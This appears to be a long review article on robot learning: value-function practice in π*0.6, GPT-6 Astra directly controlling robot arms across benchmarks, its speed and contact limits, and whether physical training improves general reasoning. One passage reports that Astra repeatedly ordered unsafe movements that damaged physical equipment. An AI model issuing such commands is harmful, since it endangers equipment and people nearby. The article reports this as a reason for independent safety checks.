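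The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty for failure, so a quick success scores best. A second network, the *value function* *V*, learns to predict the total reward still to come from what the cameras show. In a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left. To judge a stretch of movement, the software calculates its *advantage*:

*A* = (reward during the movement) + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

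Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and *V* is −100, meaning about 100 steps remain. It moves for 20 steps, which subtracts 20 points. If *V* is now −70, the advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10, because the robot has progressed faster than expected. If it has crumpled the shirt and *V* has dropped to −110, the advantage is −30.

The software labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether *A* exceeds a threshold. It always labels human corrections as positive. The policy trains on all the recordings with their labels, and when the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label. The quality scores in π0.7's training data serve a similar purpose, but the value function can identify one bad moment in an otherwise good attempt.

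Amin and colleagues compared the same model before and after it practised on the robot. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. After practice, success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. A rise from roughly 80% to 90% success would increase espresso output by only about an eighth, so most of that gain must have come from working faster.

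The robot improved with practice even without corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts each raised the rate of folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In a stricter test, the shirt started in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 independent attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

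With these gains, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for use in a factory. But people still had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and step in when things went wrong. The robot also did not learn while it worked. Engineers collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and put it back to work, so the method only partly answers the complaint that AI models stop learning once deployed.

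### Reflex or thought

One interpretation of these advances is that balance and grip are fast reflexes that engineers can build separately from thinking, so improving them makes a robot more useful but no more intelligent. Another is that practice teaches a system to notice and repair its own errors, which is a general ability.

Motion-tracking controllers support the first reading. SONIC uses one trained policy to follow a person in a virtual-reality headset, a typed request, a piece of music or a VLA. The policy needs the next pose as input, but not the reason for it. This separation also lets a slow general model work with a fast balance controller. The camera-only policy that imitated a touch-using one also supports this reading, because it kept much of the benefit of touch in the way it moved, without sensing touch itself.

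OpenAI's hand is a harder case because its policy learns something without any change to its weights, adjusting to an unfamiliar cube within minutes. But it was learning only about one hand and one cube, in a network that did nothing else.

The clearest example of diagnosis comes from a general-purpose model. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested GPT-6 Astra on five simulated touch tasks, with 100 trials in each condition. It succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 30% when touch data was added as images, and 50% when forces were given as written numbers. While inserting an HDMI plug, it inferred from a rise in vertical force that the plug was blocked, corrected the position and continued once the force fell. General reasoning helped the robot recover, but nothing in the test shows that handling objects had improved the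 model's reasoning.

π\*0.6 is the best evidence that practice itself teaches repair. Its value function recognised mistakes in recorded attempts, and training on its judgements made them rarer. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* nevertheless describes current robot policies as having no error recovery on the spot. That is too sweeping, since π\*0.6 trains on recoveries that experts demonstrate, but the value function does its work during training. When the robot is making coffee, no separate network checks whether the last movement was a mistake. Amin and colleagues also measured improvement only on the tasks the robot had practised, so it remains unknown whether 1,000 attempts at making espresso would help it notice a badly folded shirt.

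## General-purpose models controlling robots directly

GPT-6 Astra sometimes managed to insert an HDMI plug with no trained movement policy beneath it. Before 2026 such control was rare.

### From planner to controller

Google's SayCan used its language model only as a planner. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge and picking it up, each with its own controller. When a person mentioned a spill, the language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step. A second, learned score estimated how likely the skill was to work from where the robot stood. The system multiplied the two scores, ran the skill with the highest result and repeated the process. The language model supplied general knowledge, such as Williams's example that a placemat makes a poor rag. But it never chose a position for the gripper, so the robot could only perform skills on the list.

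In 2024 Teyun Kwon and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could write out whole paths for a gripper, although it needed separate vision software to find the objects. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues measured what models could do by July 2026. Models that had to direct every movement of a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of trials in kitchen tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. No model could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. The models did better at steering a four-legged robot using a trained walking policy. Anthropic had used the same kind of robot in Project Fetch, in which Claude helped employees who weren't roboticists program it to fetch a beach ball.

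OpenAI released Astra two months later, on September 3. Within about a week, an OpenAI employee had used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Williams adds that the painting took five attempts.

### One movement at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a set-up in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, using Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. At each turn, Astra receives the instruction, pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the current position of both grippers. It replies with a target for one or both grippers: three coordinates, three angles and how far to open the gripper. Software converts the target into joint angles and moves the arm there. Astra then gets new pictures and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target.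 It can take up to 100 turns, and the simulator pauses while Astra computes its reply.

The conversion is pure geometry. Take a flat arm with two links of length *L*, and a target at distance *d* from the shoulder in direction φ. The law of cosines gives the elbow angle θ₂, and the shoulder angle θ₁ follows:

cos θ₂ = (*d*² − 2*L*²) / 2*L*²

θ₁ = φ − θ₂/2

If each link is 30 centimetres long and the target is 30 centimetres across and 30 up, then *d*² is 1,800, φ is 45 degrees, cos θ₂ is 0 and θ₂ is 90 degrees. The shoulder angle is 0, so the first link lies flat and the second points straight up. A target more than 60 centimetres away would make the cosine greater than 1, which is impossible, so the software would reject it and request another. Real arms have more joints and harder equations, but no step requires a trained network, and Astra alone sets the gripper's target position.

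One trial illustrates how much the feedback matters. Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every coordinate without explaining the change, and asked for a pair of scissors. Astra tried to move the gripper towards the scissors, but the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. Its output attributed the error to confusing forward with back, and it changed direction. When the gripper later stopped before closing fully, Astra treated this as a sign that it was holding something and lifted it a few millimetres to check. Astra succeeded in four of eight scenes with the signs reversed, compared with all eight without the reversal. The limits in its tool description had also changed sign, which may have been a clue.

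### The RoboDojo result

Astra was given 50 trials on each of 42 tasks and completed 472 of the 2,100. That put it ahead of all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which was DM0.5.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
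| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| **Average** | **22.48%** | **19.34%** |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks in the first row. Without them, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations for these tasks, so the specialised policies had no examples to learn from. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Astra is better at handling requests nobody has demonstrated, but weak evidence that it is the better controller in general.

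Results differ even more between individual tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials and completed an equation in 40%, while no specialised policy reached 5% on either task. But it fitted tubes into a rack in none of its 50 trials, against 59.3% for the best policy, and built a tower in 2%, against 78.7%. In one trial of a mahjong task, it picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it never completed the task, which the best policy did in 90% of trials.

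OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% of trials with the same tools, and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.92% of a smaller set. All three models used the same geometric software, so it can't explain why Astra did about 25 times as well as GPT-5.5.

The comparison wasn't perfectly even. Astra received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, and nobody reran the specialised policies with that text. But the set-up gave Astra no depth measurements and kept only the two latest sets of pictures, which probably lowered its scores for precision and memory.

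### How one model can score 16% or 82%

Other researchers have tested Astra on RoboDojo under different rules. Zhou and colleagues gave the model demonstrations and the cameras' positions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks and reports most of the other figures below.

| What controlled the robot on RoboDojo | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% |
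| Astra, one movement per decision | 15.56% |
| Astra, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 22.48% |
| Astra with demonstrations, as tested by Zhou and colleagues | 26.92% |
| Astra with notes from the training demonstrations | 29.67% |
| Astra with those notes, checking π0.5's movements | 54.17% |
| Astra with notes and up to ten times the usual steps | 81.9% |

Astra prepares the notes in a separate phase before the test, using the demonstrations that specialised policies normally train on. It writes instructions, saves useful movements and pictures, and programs small tools, for instance to adapt a stored grasp to an object's new position. The researchers then freeze this package and give it to Astra at the start of every trial. Astra's weights never change, but it has still learned from robot data. The 81.9% is therefore evidence that a model doesn't have to be retrained for each task,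 but it doesn't show that robot recordings are unnecessary.

The extra steps matter most. Success roughly tripled when the step limit rose tenfold, because Astra often detected a failed grasp and was still correcting it when the usual limit ended the trial. If each of the ten allowances of steps had been an independent attempt with a 30% chance of success, the overall success rate would have been 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%. The actual figure is lower partly because some mistakes ruin the rest of the trial.

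Even without demonstrations or extra steps, Astra scored 15.56% on RoboDojo in one study and 22.48% in another. The studies used different software around the model, and small choices there have large effects, so a score means little without those details. When Astra had to specify joint angles instead of gripper positions, its score fell from 15.56% to 9.72%. When it could choose how many movements to issue at a time, from one to four, its score rose from 15.56% to 20%.

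Results can also depend on the benchmark. On Nvidia's RoboLab, an agent running Astra reached 74.8%, against 51.0% for the best specialised model. RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks emphasise recognising objects, relating them to each other and following procedures, all of which suit Astra. The benchmark supplies no training demonstrations, so this result doesn't depend on having them in Astra's input.

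### When a demonstration helps

Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra one demonstration of each task, recorded with the objects in different places. Over 340 matched trials, its success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% when the demonstration was given as pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was described in words. With the pictures, Astra succeeded in 31 trials it had failed without them and failed in 48 where it had succeeded, a difference that chance could produce about one time in 15. With the descriptions, it gained 18 successes and lost 52, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

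Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered kitchen and tabletop scenes. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
| First and last pictures only | 46% |
| Pictures from throughout the task | 64% |
| Step-by-step description | 78% |
| Description and the recorded movements | 82% |
| Pictures, description and movements | 86% |

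The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Astra tended to fail for different reasons in each. In LIBERO-Plus, it often failed because it had misunderstood something. It took a bowl from the top of a cabinet when the right one was in the drawer, and it kept reaching into a microwave from above, where the door was in the way. A demonstration corrects mistakes like these. On RoboDojo, Astra already had a written description of the task and mostly lacked accuracy. It had failed every matched trial on 15 of the experiment's 34 tasks, and a demonstration with pictures produced only two successes in 150 further trials on those tasks.

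Copying a demonstration can also cause errors. If Astra copies a gripper position from a scene where the cup was six centimetres further left, it will miss the cup. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the decline, though they didn't test it. The packages of notes reduce this risk because they draw on many examples and include programs for adjusting the positions. On SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, the packages raised success on four tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. They helped least on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations.

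机器之心 reports that Wenli Xiao, of Carnegie Mellon University, showed Astra a new task by recording a video of a person doing it, and that Astra repeated the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. Experience from failed attempts may also help Astra. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), it failed twice to water a plant in simulation, then succeeded in a third run that included feedback. Both reports are closer to anecdotes than to measurements.

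### Pairing Astra with π0.5

Specialised policies do well on many of the contact tasks that are hard for Astra, so combining the two is an obvious idea. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares two ways of combining Astra with a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo.

In the first setup, Astra set goals and π0.5 carried them out, much as in SayCan. The pair succeeded in 5.83% of trials, no better than π0.5 by itself. Astra improved results only in the second setup, where π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them before the robot moved. Success rose to 23.61% when Astra checked each movement and to 25.83% when it checked four at a time.

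A test on a physical robot suggests the same. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 25% of the time when it picked from a menu of ready-made movements. On a harder test, in which it watched the cameras and directed the arm itself, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Toloka, which employs Toropov and sells training data, ran the test.

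In the July tests by Berman and colleagues, older Claude models mostly made the trained policy they supervised perform worse. The best ones recovered most of the loss, but improved on the policy's performance only on tasks it couldn't do alone.

Pairing Astra with π0.5 can reduce or increase token use, which seems to depend on how often Astra checks π0.5's movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into a good starting position before π0.5 took over. This approach reached 48% on part of RoboDojo and used 12.5 million tokens per trial, compared with 22.6 million when Astra controlled everything. But when Astra had to approve π0.5's movements one by one, it used three times its usual number of tokens.

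### Too slow for a moving world

Nvidia's agent took about 18.6 seconds per decision on RoboLab. A policy that issues 50 commands a second would send 930 in that time. RoboDojo's usual limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per trial, but Astra with its notes needed an average of 55 minutes of computation per trial under those limits. When the limits were raised tenfold, a trial took more than three hours.

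None of this lowers a score when the simulator waits for the model to respond. The 12-benchmark study's team also built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running. There, Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner was turned off about 90 seconds too late and the egg burned.

General-purpose models are even further from being able to control a robot's balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a legged robot would need about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested made fewer than one every two seconds. According to 机器之心, when somebody tried to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 Hz, the run lasted five seconds.

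Engineers get around this by giving the fast work to something else. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) describes HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford in which Astra controls a Unitree G1 humanoid without a vision-language-action model in the middle layer. Astra uses a memory of where things are and a library of reusable motor skills, which together let the robot fetch medicine from a drawer that its camera couldn't see at the start. The robot was slow, and the team sped up the videos considerably. HomeBody removes one trained layer, but people still had to build the motor skills specifically for the G1.

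Astra can also write the fast controller. Zhang and colleagues asked it to program two simulated hands to play the piano. The program sent commands 20 times a second without calling Astra, which revised the code between attempts. After 33 attempts at a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means every note is right and none is missing. A recording of a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. When the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones and ran the same program, the score fell to 0.68, so the code was partly specific to the original version of the tune.

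Cost is a smaller obstacle than time, at least for experiments, but it is still too high for simple household tasks such as stacking a few blocks. Toropov spent about $5 per trial. At the 12-benchmark study's approximate rate of $1 per million tokens, Astra alone costs about $16 per RoboDojo success, and the combination of notes and π0.5 costs about $36.

### Contact and mistakes that last

The same researchers ran Astra on eight physical robots without any demonstrations. It picked up rigid objects and put them down in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm, and never inserted a plug in 11 trials on three machines. With a many-jointed hand, it made no successful grasps in three trials, but succeeded in all three trials after a person wrote out suitable grasps for it.

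Zhou and colleagues built a test around this weakness. Its instructions are simple, but the robot has to turn and move objects within tight geometric limits. Astra succeeded only 11.1% of the time. Some of Astra's failures come from not planning ahead. Asked to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, Astra opened the drawer first, which blocked its way to the bowl. A person would foresee the problem or close the drawer again.

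Limited camera views cause some of the failures. When a single arm tried to put a flower in a vase, the stem and gripper hid the vase's mouth from the wrist camera, and the attempt failed. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. A policy trained on teleoperation would rarely learn to move a camera for a better view, because the person driving the robot usually looks at the scene directly and has no reason to do so.

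Astra also misjudges whether it has finished. In a RoboDojo task, it saw a mug's handle overlap a peg in the picture and concluded that the mug was hanging there. The peg wasn't through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In another, it put a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled them off.

Extra steps can't help after a serious mistake. When Astra knocked over a cup of liquid, it stood the cup up again, but the liquid had already spilled. Some mistakes on physical robots wouldn't register in a simulator. One robot's fingers strained against an object until they reached 62°C, and another made an emergency stop when it touched the table while folding a thin cloth. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their own tests on physical robots after Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was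 a full success. Because the test was interrupted, this isn't a fair estimate of Astra's reliability, but it is a good reason to put an independent safety check between such a model and a robot.

### Two months later

Newer general-purpose models have already improved on these results. XDOF, a robot infrastructure supplier, runs a test called Ember-0 in which models attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each, on physical two-armed robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. That is roughly 94 and 198 successes out of 480, far too large a difference to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in the rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. XDOF expects models will soon do too well for the test to be useful.

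Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim in November, a month after the company's first test with physical robot arms. In this simulation, a model controls a Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. It gets five practice runs per task, then works in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it has written.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 trials |
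|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart, so these models can do some tasks that involve contact. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 trials, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Figure's Helix 02, a specialised model, had loaded a physical dishwasher ten months earlier, though in a kitchen the company chose.

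These gains fit the prediction that each new general-purpose model will control robots better than the last. They are weaker evidence that no robot data is involved, because developers could have added some in two months.

### What Astra may have learned from robots

Outsiders still don't know how much robot data went into Astra. OpenAI presented the model mainly as better at using computers, with examples from game development and electrical engineering, but the company had opened its teleoperation laboratory well before the release. Even without recordings from that laboratory, Astra's training data probably included material about robots, since robotics papers, control code and public datasets are common on the web.

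Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out benchmark material in the training data. Memorised answers probably don't explain the RoboDojo result, because the benchmark came out only about two months before Astra. It is much harder to rule out that Astra's training included general practice with robot arms.

Astra's scores are some evidence that the teleoperation recordings don't explain its skill. RoboDojo includes two of the tasks that OpenAI's operators recorded, folding clothes and making toast, and Astra should have been good at both if the recordings were the explanation. With partial credit, it scored 76.4 out of 100 at folding clothes, while the best of the four leading specialised policies scored 57.5. At making toast, Astra scored 0.5 and the best of the four scored 12.7.

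Astra's preference for gripper positions over joint angles also suggests that it reasons about space as people describe it, but only weakly, because many robot datasets record gripper positions too. Its tolerance of altered camera images is slightly better evidence. It picked up the object in all eight scenes when the researchers turned every picture upside down, and in six when they mirrored the pictures. Robot recordings seldom look like that, so memorised links between pictures and movements wouldn't have been enough.

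Practice with computers could have taught Astra some of the skills it uses to control a robot arm. An agent that edits a three-dimensional model looks at the screen, moves something, looks again and corrects the error, and Astra controls an arm in the same way. Such practice could explain Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.5 even if Astra was trained on no robot data, but training on a large set of robot recordings could also explain it.

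Berman and colleagues described the general-purpose models in their July tests as having "no robotics training". If that is right, the best confirmed result without such training is Claude Mythos Preview's 5.5% on kitchen tasks, and nobody can say how much of Astra's improvement since then came from general ability. The cleanest way to find out would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with and one without robot material in its training data.

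### Bodies, or records of them

If Astra did learn without any robot data, it would contradict Brooks's requirement that a machine get all its knowledge through its own sensors, at least for simple handling. It wouldn't show that bodies are unnecessary for intelligence, because Astra's grounding, like that of Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent, would have come from people with bodies, who wrote the repair manuals, photographed the kitchens and drew the gearboxes.

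If Astra learned to handle objects from human records, it should be good at what people write down or photograph and poor at what they leave out. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. Astra is good at choosing which object to pick up, ordering the steps of a task and predicting which way a door opens. It is bad at judging force and at the last few millimetres of an insertion, which people do by feel and rarely describe.

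One RoboDojo task, pushing a T-shaped block across a table until it matches an outline, fits less well. Hardly anyone writes about how such a block turns when pushed off-centre, yet Astra succeeded in 60% of trials and the best specialised policy in 0.7%. Astra probably did well because the camera shows the result of every push and another push can correct it. But when Astra fits a tube into a rack, its gripper hides the hole, and when it builds a tower, one bad movement knocks the tower down. In the experiment with extra steps, the precision tasks gained the most, which supports this explanation.

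Astra's skill would then come partly from records and partly from acting and looking during the task. Acting and looking require a body, real or simulated, but only while the model is working. To separate the two sources of skill, researchers could use objects whose behaviour can't be learned from records, such as the identical-looking boxes in the warehouse example, half of which are top-heavy. Astra could learn from reading that some boxes tip over easily, but it would have to push these boxes to find out which ones do.

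## Does physical training improve thinking away from the robot?

A robot that pushes enough boxes can learn which ones are top-heavy. For robotics to speed up general AI, this training would also have to make the robot's model better at non-physical tasks, such as debugging a program. Researchers call it *transfer* when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. GPT-6 Astra's skill with robot arms may be transfer in the opposite direction, from general training to robots.

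Researchers use "embodied" for two kinds of training data with very different effects. One kind is questions and answers about robots. A model sees a picture of a table and learns to answer "Which cup is closest to the gripper?" with "the red one". The other kind is robot actions. The model sees the same picture and learns to output the movements that would pick up the cup. Only action data pairs a command with its result, which is what a body supplies. But the reported gains in reasoning come mostly from questions and answers, which people and software can write about any picture.

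### Learning to answer questions about robots

The most direct before-and-after comparison comes from Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-R1.5*. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text, and trained it on more than 15 billion tokens of mostly robot-related questions. The model learned to estimate distances, divide a job into steps and point to the part of a tool that a robot should hold. It gave every answer as text, including coordinates. In some questions, software had removed a step from a plan or swapped two, and the model had to find and correct the mistake.

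| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and correcting physical tasks (4 tests) | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| Pointing at objects and places (9 tests) | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Spatial reasoning (8 tests) | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| General vision (7 tests) | 78.6 | 78.3 |

The general vision tests include charts, science diagrams and exam questions with pictures. Three scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest rise was from 52.0 to 54.8 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions in many subjects. This is the comparison's best evidence of transfer, but it is weak. If the researchers used the standard validation set of 900 questions, chance could easily produce a rise of that size. The gain could also come from the general vision and logic data they mixed in to prevent forgetting, or from their later rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems.

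Even spatial reasoning improved only on some tests. The model's score rose from 78.2 to 87.1 for judging which of two points is further away, but fell from 65.1 to 62.6 for answering open questions about its surroundings. The planning tests concern physical jobs, such as what a person in a kitchen should do next, so the higher scores are not evidence that the model became better at planning a proof. Yuan and colleagues report no tests of mathematics or language without pictures.

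In *Vlaser*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training even helps with controlling a robot. They trained a small model on robot-related questions, and its average score on 12 tests of embodied reasoning rose from 15.2 to 45.3. Much of the gain came from pointing tasks. The score on a test of choosing where to put an object rose from 5.2 to 74.0, probably because the original model had barely learned to answer with coordinates. The researchers then turned the original and the improved model into robot policies and tested both in simulation.

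| Starting model | WidowX arm | Two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8% | 55.8% |
| Trained on general robot questions | 43.2% | 54.5% |
| Trained on questions about the test robot's own scenes | 65.1% | 67.5% |

Tripling the reasoning score made no clear difference to control. Questions about the robot's own scenes did help, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's familiarity with images from that robot's camera.

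Yuan and colleagues are more optimistic. A policy built on their model, without large-scale pretraining on robot actions, succeeded in 92.4% of trials on one set of simulated tasks, against 72.7% for π0.5. However, they wrote some of their questions about recordings of the same kind of robot, so their result is compatible with *Vlaser*'s. If learning to reason about one robot's scenes barely helps a model control another robot, large gains in algebra seem unlikely. They aren't impossible, because the model replies in words when it does algebra, which makes algebra closer to answering questions than motor control is.

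### Robot actions and forgetting

Training on robot actions often damages what a model already knows. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on robot recordings alone. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so forgetting what objects look like can't explain the whole drop. The model had probably stopped answering yes or no at all. The score therefore exaggerates how much knowledge the model lost, but a model in that state can't use what it knows to answer questions.

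A model with a single adjustable number *w* shows why this happens. Suppose its error on language is (*w* − 1)² and its error on robot actions is (*w* + 1)². If a share λ of the training concerns actions, training minimises

(1 − λ)(*w* − 1)² + λ(*w* + 1)²

which is smallest at *w* = 1 − 2λ. The language error is then 4λ². It is 0 with no action data, 4 with nothing else, and 1 with an equal mixture. Mixing in general data therefore reduces forgetting without preventing it. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers and may find settings that suit both tasks, but action training alone gives it no reason to look for them.

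Results vary when models are trained on a mixture of robot and general data. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a weighted mixture intended to preserve perception and reasoning. Yu and colleagues tried equal parts of each, and the general scores still fell steeply. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that π0.5 did poorly on most tests of answering questions about pictures, although its training had included general data.

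Other methods protect the original weights. *TwinBrainVLA* keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains a second copy that can use the first one's internal results. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. A single 7-billion-parameter model reached only 44.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. *Actions as Language* kept the losses minor by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In November 2026, *Bring Back Language to Actions* proposed merging the weights of a finished robot policy with those of a vision-language model to restore the lost abilities. All this work aims to preserve or restore the model's original abilities. If training on robot actions greatly improved general reasoning, researchers would probably have noticed by now, though few have tested for it.

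Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training*, came closest to isolating the effect of action data. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model in different ways and tested each on 6,052 questions about pictures from robot trials. They then trained every version on the same robot demonstrations and measured how often it picked up the right object. The last column averages their results for three kinds of instruction.

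| First stage of training | Score on questions | Later success at picking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.64% | 4% |
| Questions and answers | 82.72% | 2% |
| Actions only | 0.00% | 13% |
| Both | 80.39% | 12% |

Training the model on actions as well as questions and answers lowered its score by 2.33 points, which means about 140 more wrong answers. That difference is too large for the choice of questions to explain, though another training run might give a different result. So action data did not improve even reasoning about robots, where a gain should be easiest to find. But the models compared did not get the same amount of training, and all the tests involved robots.

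Liu and colleagues also conclude that a model's score on these questions predicts how well it will control a robot, but their own figures give only mixed support. The version that scored zero on the questions later succeeded more often at controlling a robot than the one that scored 82.72%. The best result, 27%, came from a model that had trained on both kinds of data in both stages.

### What text leaves out

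Another approach is to look for gaps in models that have never had a body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had four language models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used in two large surveys. For "flower", the scales included how exciting it is, how much people experience it by smell and how much they experience it by moving the torso. A model counted as matching people on a scale if its ratings agreed with one person's about as well as another person's did.

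| Type of scale | Matches, all four models | Matches, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size and other general qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Body movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worst on movement, as one would expect if text leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies. But GPT-4 matched people on the scale for hands and arms, even though it has neither, and it was the only model to match them on any sensory or movement scale. It was trained on pictures as well as text, and it improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. The pictures probably helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini, which was also trained on pictures, matched people on none of the sensory or movement scales.

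Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap in movement may exist because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because movement concepts depend more heavily on having moved. A later study described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* gives somewhat more support to the first explanation, because further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. The model improved without moving, though the ratings it was trained on came from people who had moved.

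Even if the gap is real, it may not matter for abstract work. A model can misjudge how much people use their torsos to experience a flower and still solve an equation. All four models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact counts describe old technology.

### People without sight or arms

Studies of people born blind show how much language can convey about what they cannot see. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour much as sighted people did. Both groups thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they made similar inferences about invented objects. Conversation had apparently taught blind participants more about why things have the colours they do than about which colours those are.

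In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments in which people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements about as well as other people, though results varied somewhat between individuals. Some theories hold that people understand an action by silently imitating it in their own motor system. If that were so, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs.

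These findings count against the idea that a concept requires the particular sense or limb it involves. They are much weaker evidence about machines without bodies, because everyone in these studies had other senses and other ways to move, and researchers cannot raise a person with no senses or movement for comparison.

Small language models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can add vision and change little else. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained models on different amounts of text, with and without pictures. In 2023 they reported that pictures made word learning more efficient, but almost only when text was scarce, and sometimes not even then. In 2024 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, had a track for models that also learned from images, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline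 models.

If pictures help mainly when text is scarce, physical experience might likewise let a machine learn from less data without making a heavily trained model more capable. That could help explain how children learn so quickly, but it would matter less to companies that already have trillions of words of text. These experiments added pictures but not actions, so they can't show what acting would contribute.

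### Expert reasoning without a body

The achievements of models are the strongest evidence that abstract thought can do without a body. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Without internet access, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92%. One problem concerned the patterns that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which a model can work on with equations and a numerical simulation, without any physical experience of fluids.

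In the months before that test, AI agents had also solved the "dying percolation conjecture" and the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether smooth fluid flows can break down. Chandra and colleagues add that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so the agents weren't simply relying on a mathematician's guidance.

OpenAI may have trained Astra on robot recordings, so Astra is an imperfect example of a model without physical training. Still, recordings of robots folding clothes seem unlikely to teach a model quantum field theory. AlphaProof is a better example because it learned from formal proofs and a proof checker.

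These results refute the claim that a system needs its own body to reason at an expert level in abstract subjects, though such reasoning may still depend on bodies somewhere in its history. Harnad suggests that constraints inherent in human language at very large scale may explain why language models do so well without their own senses.

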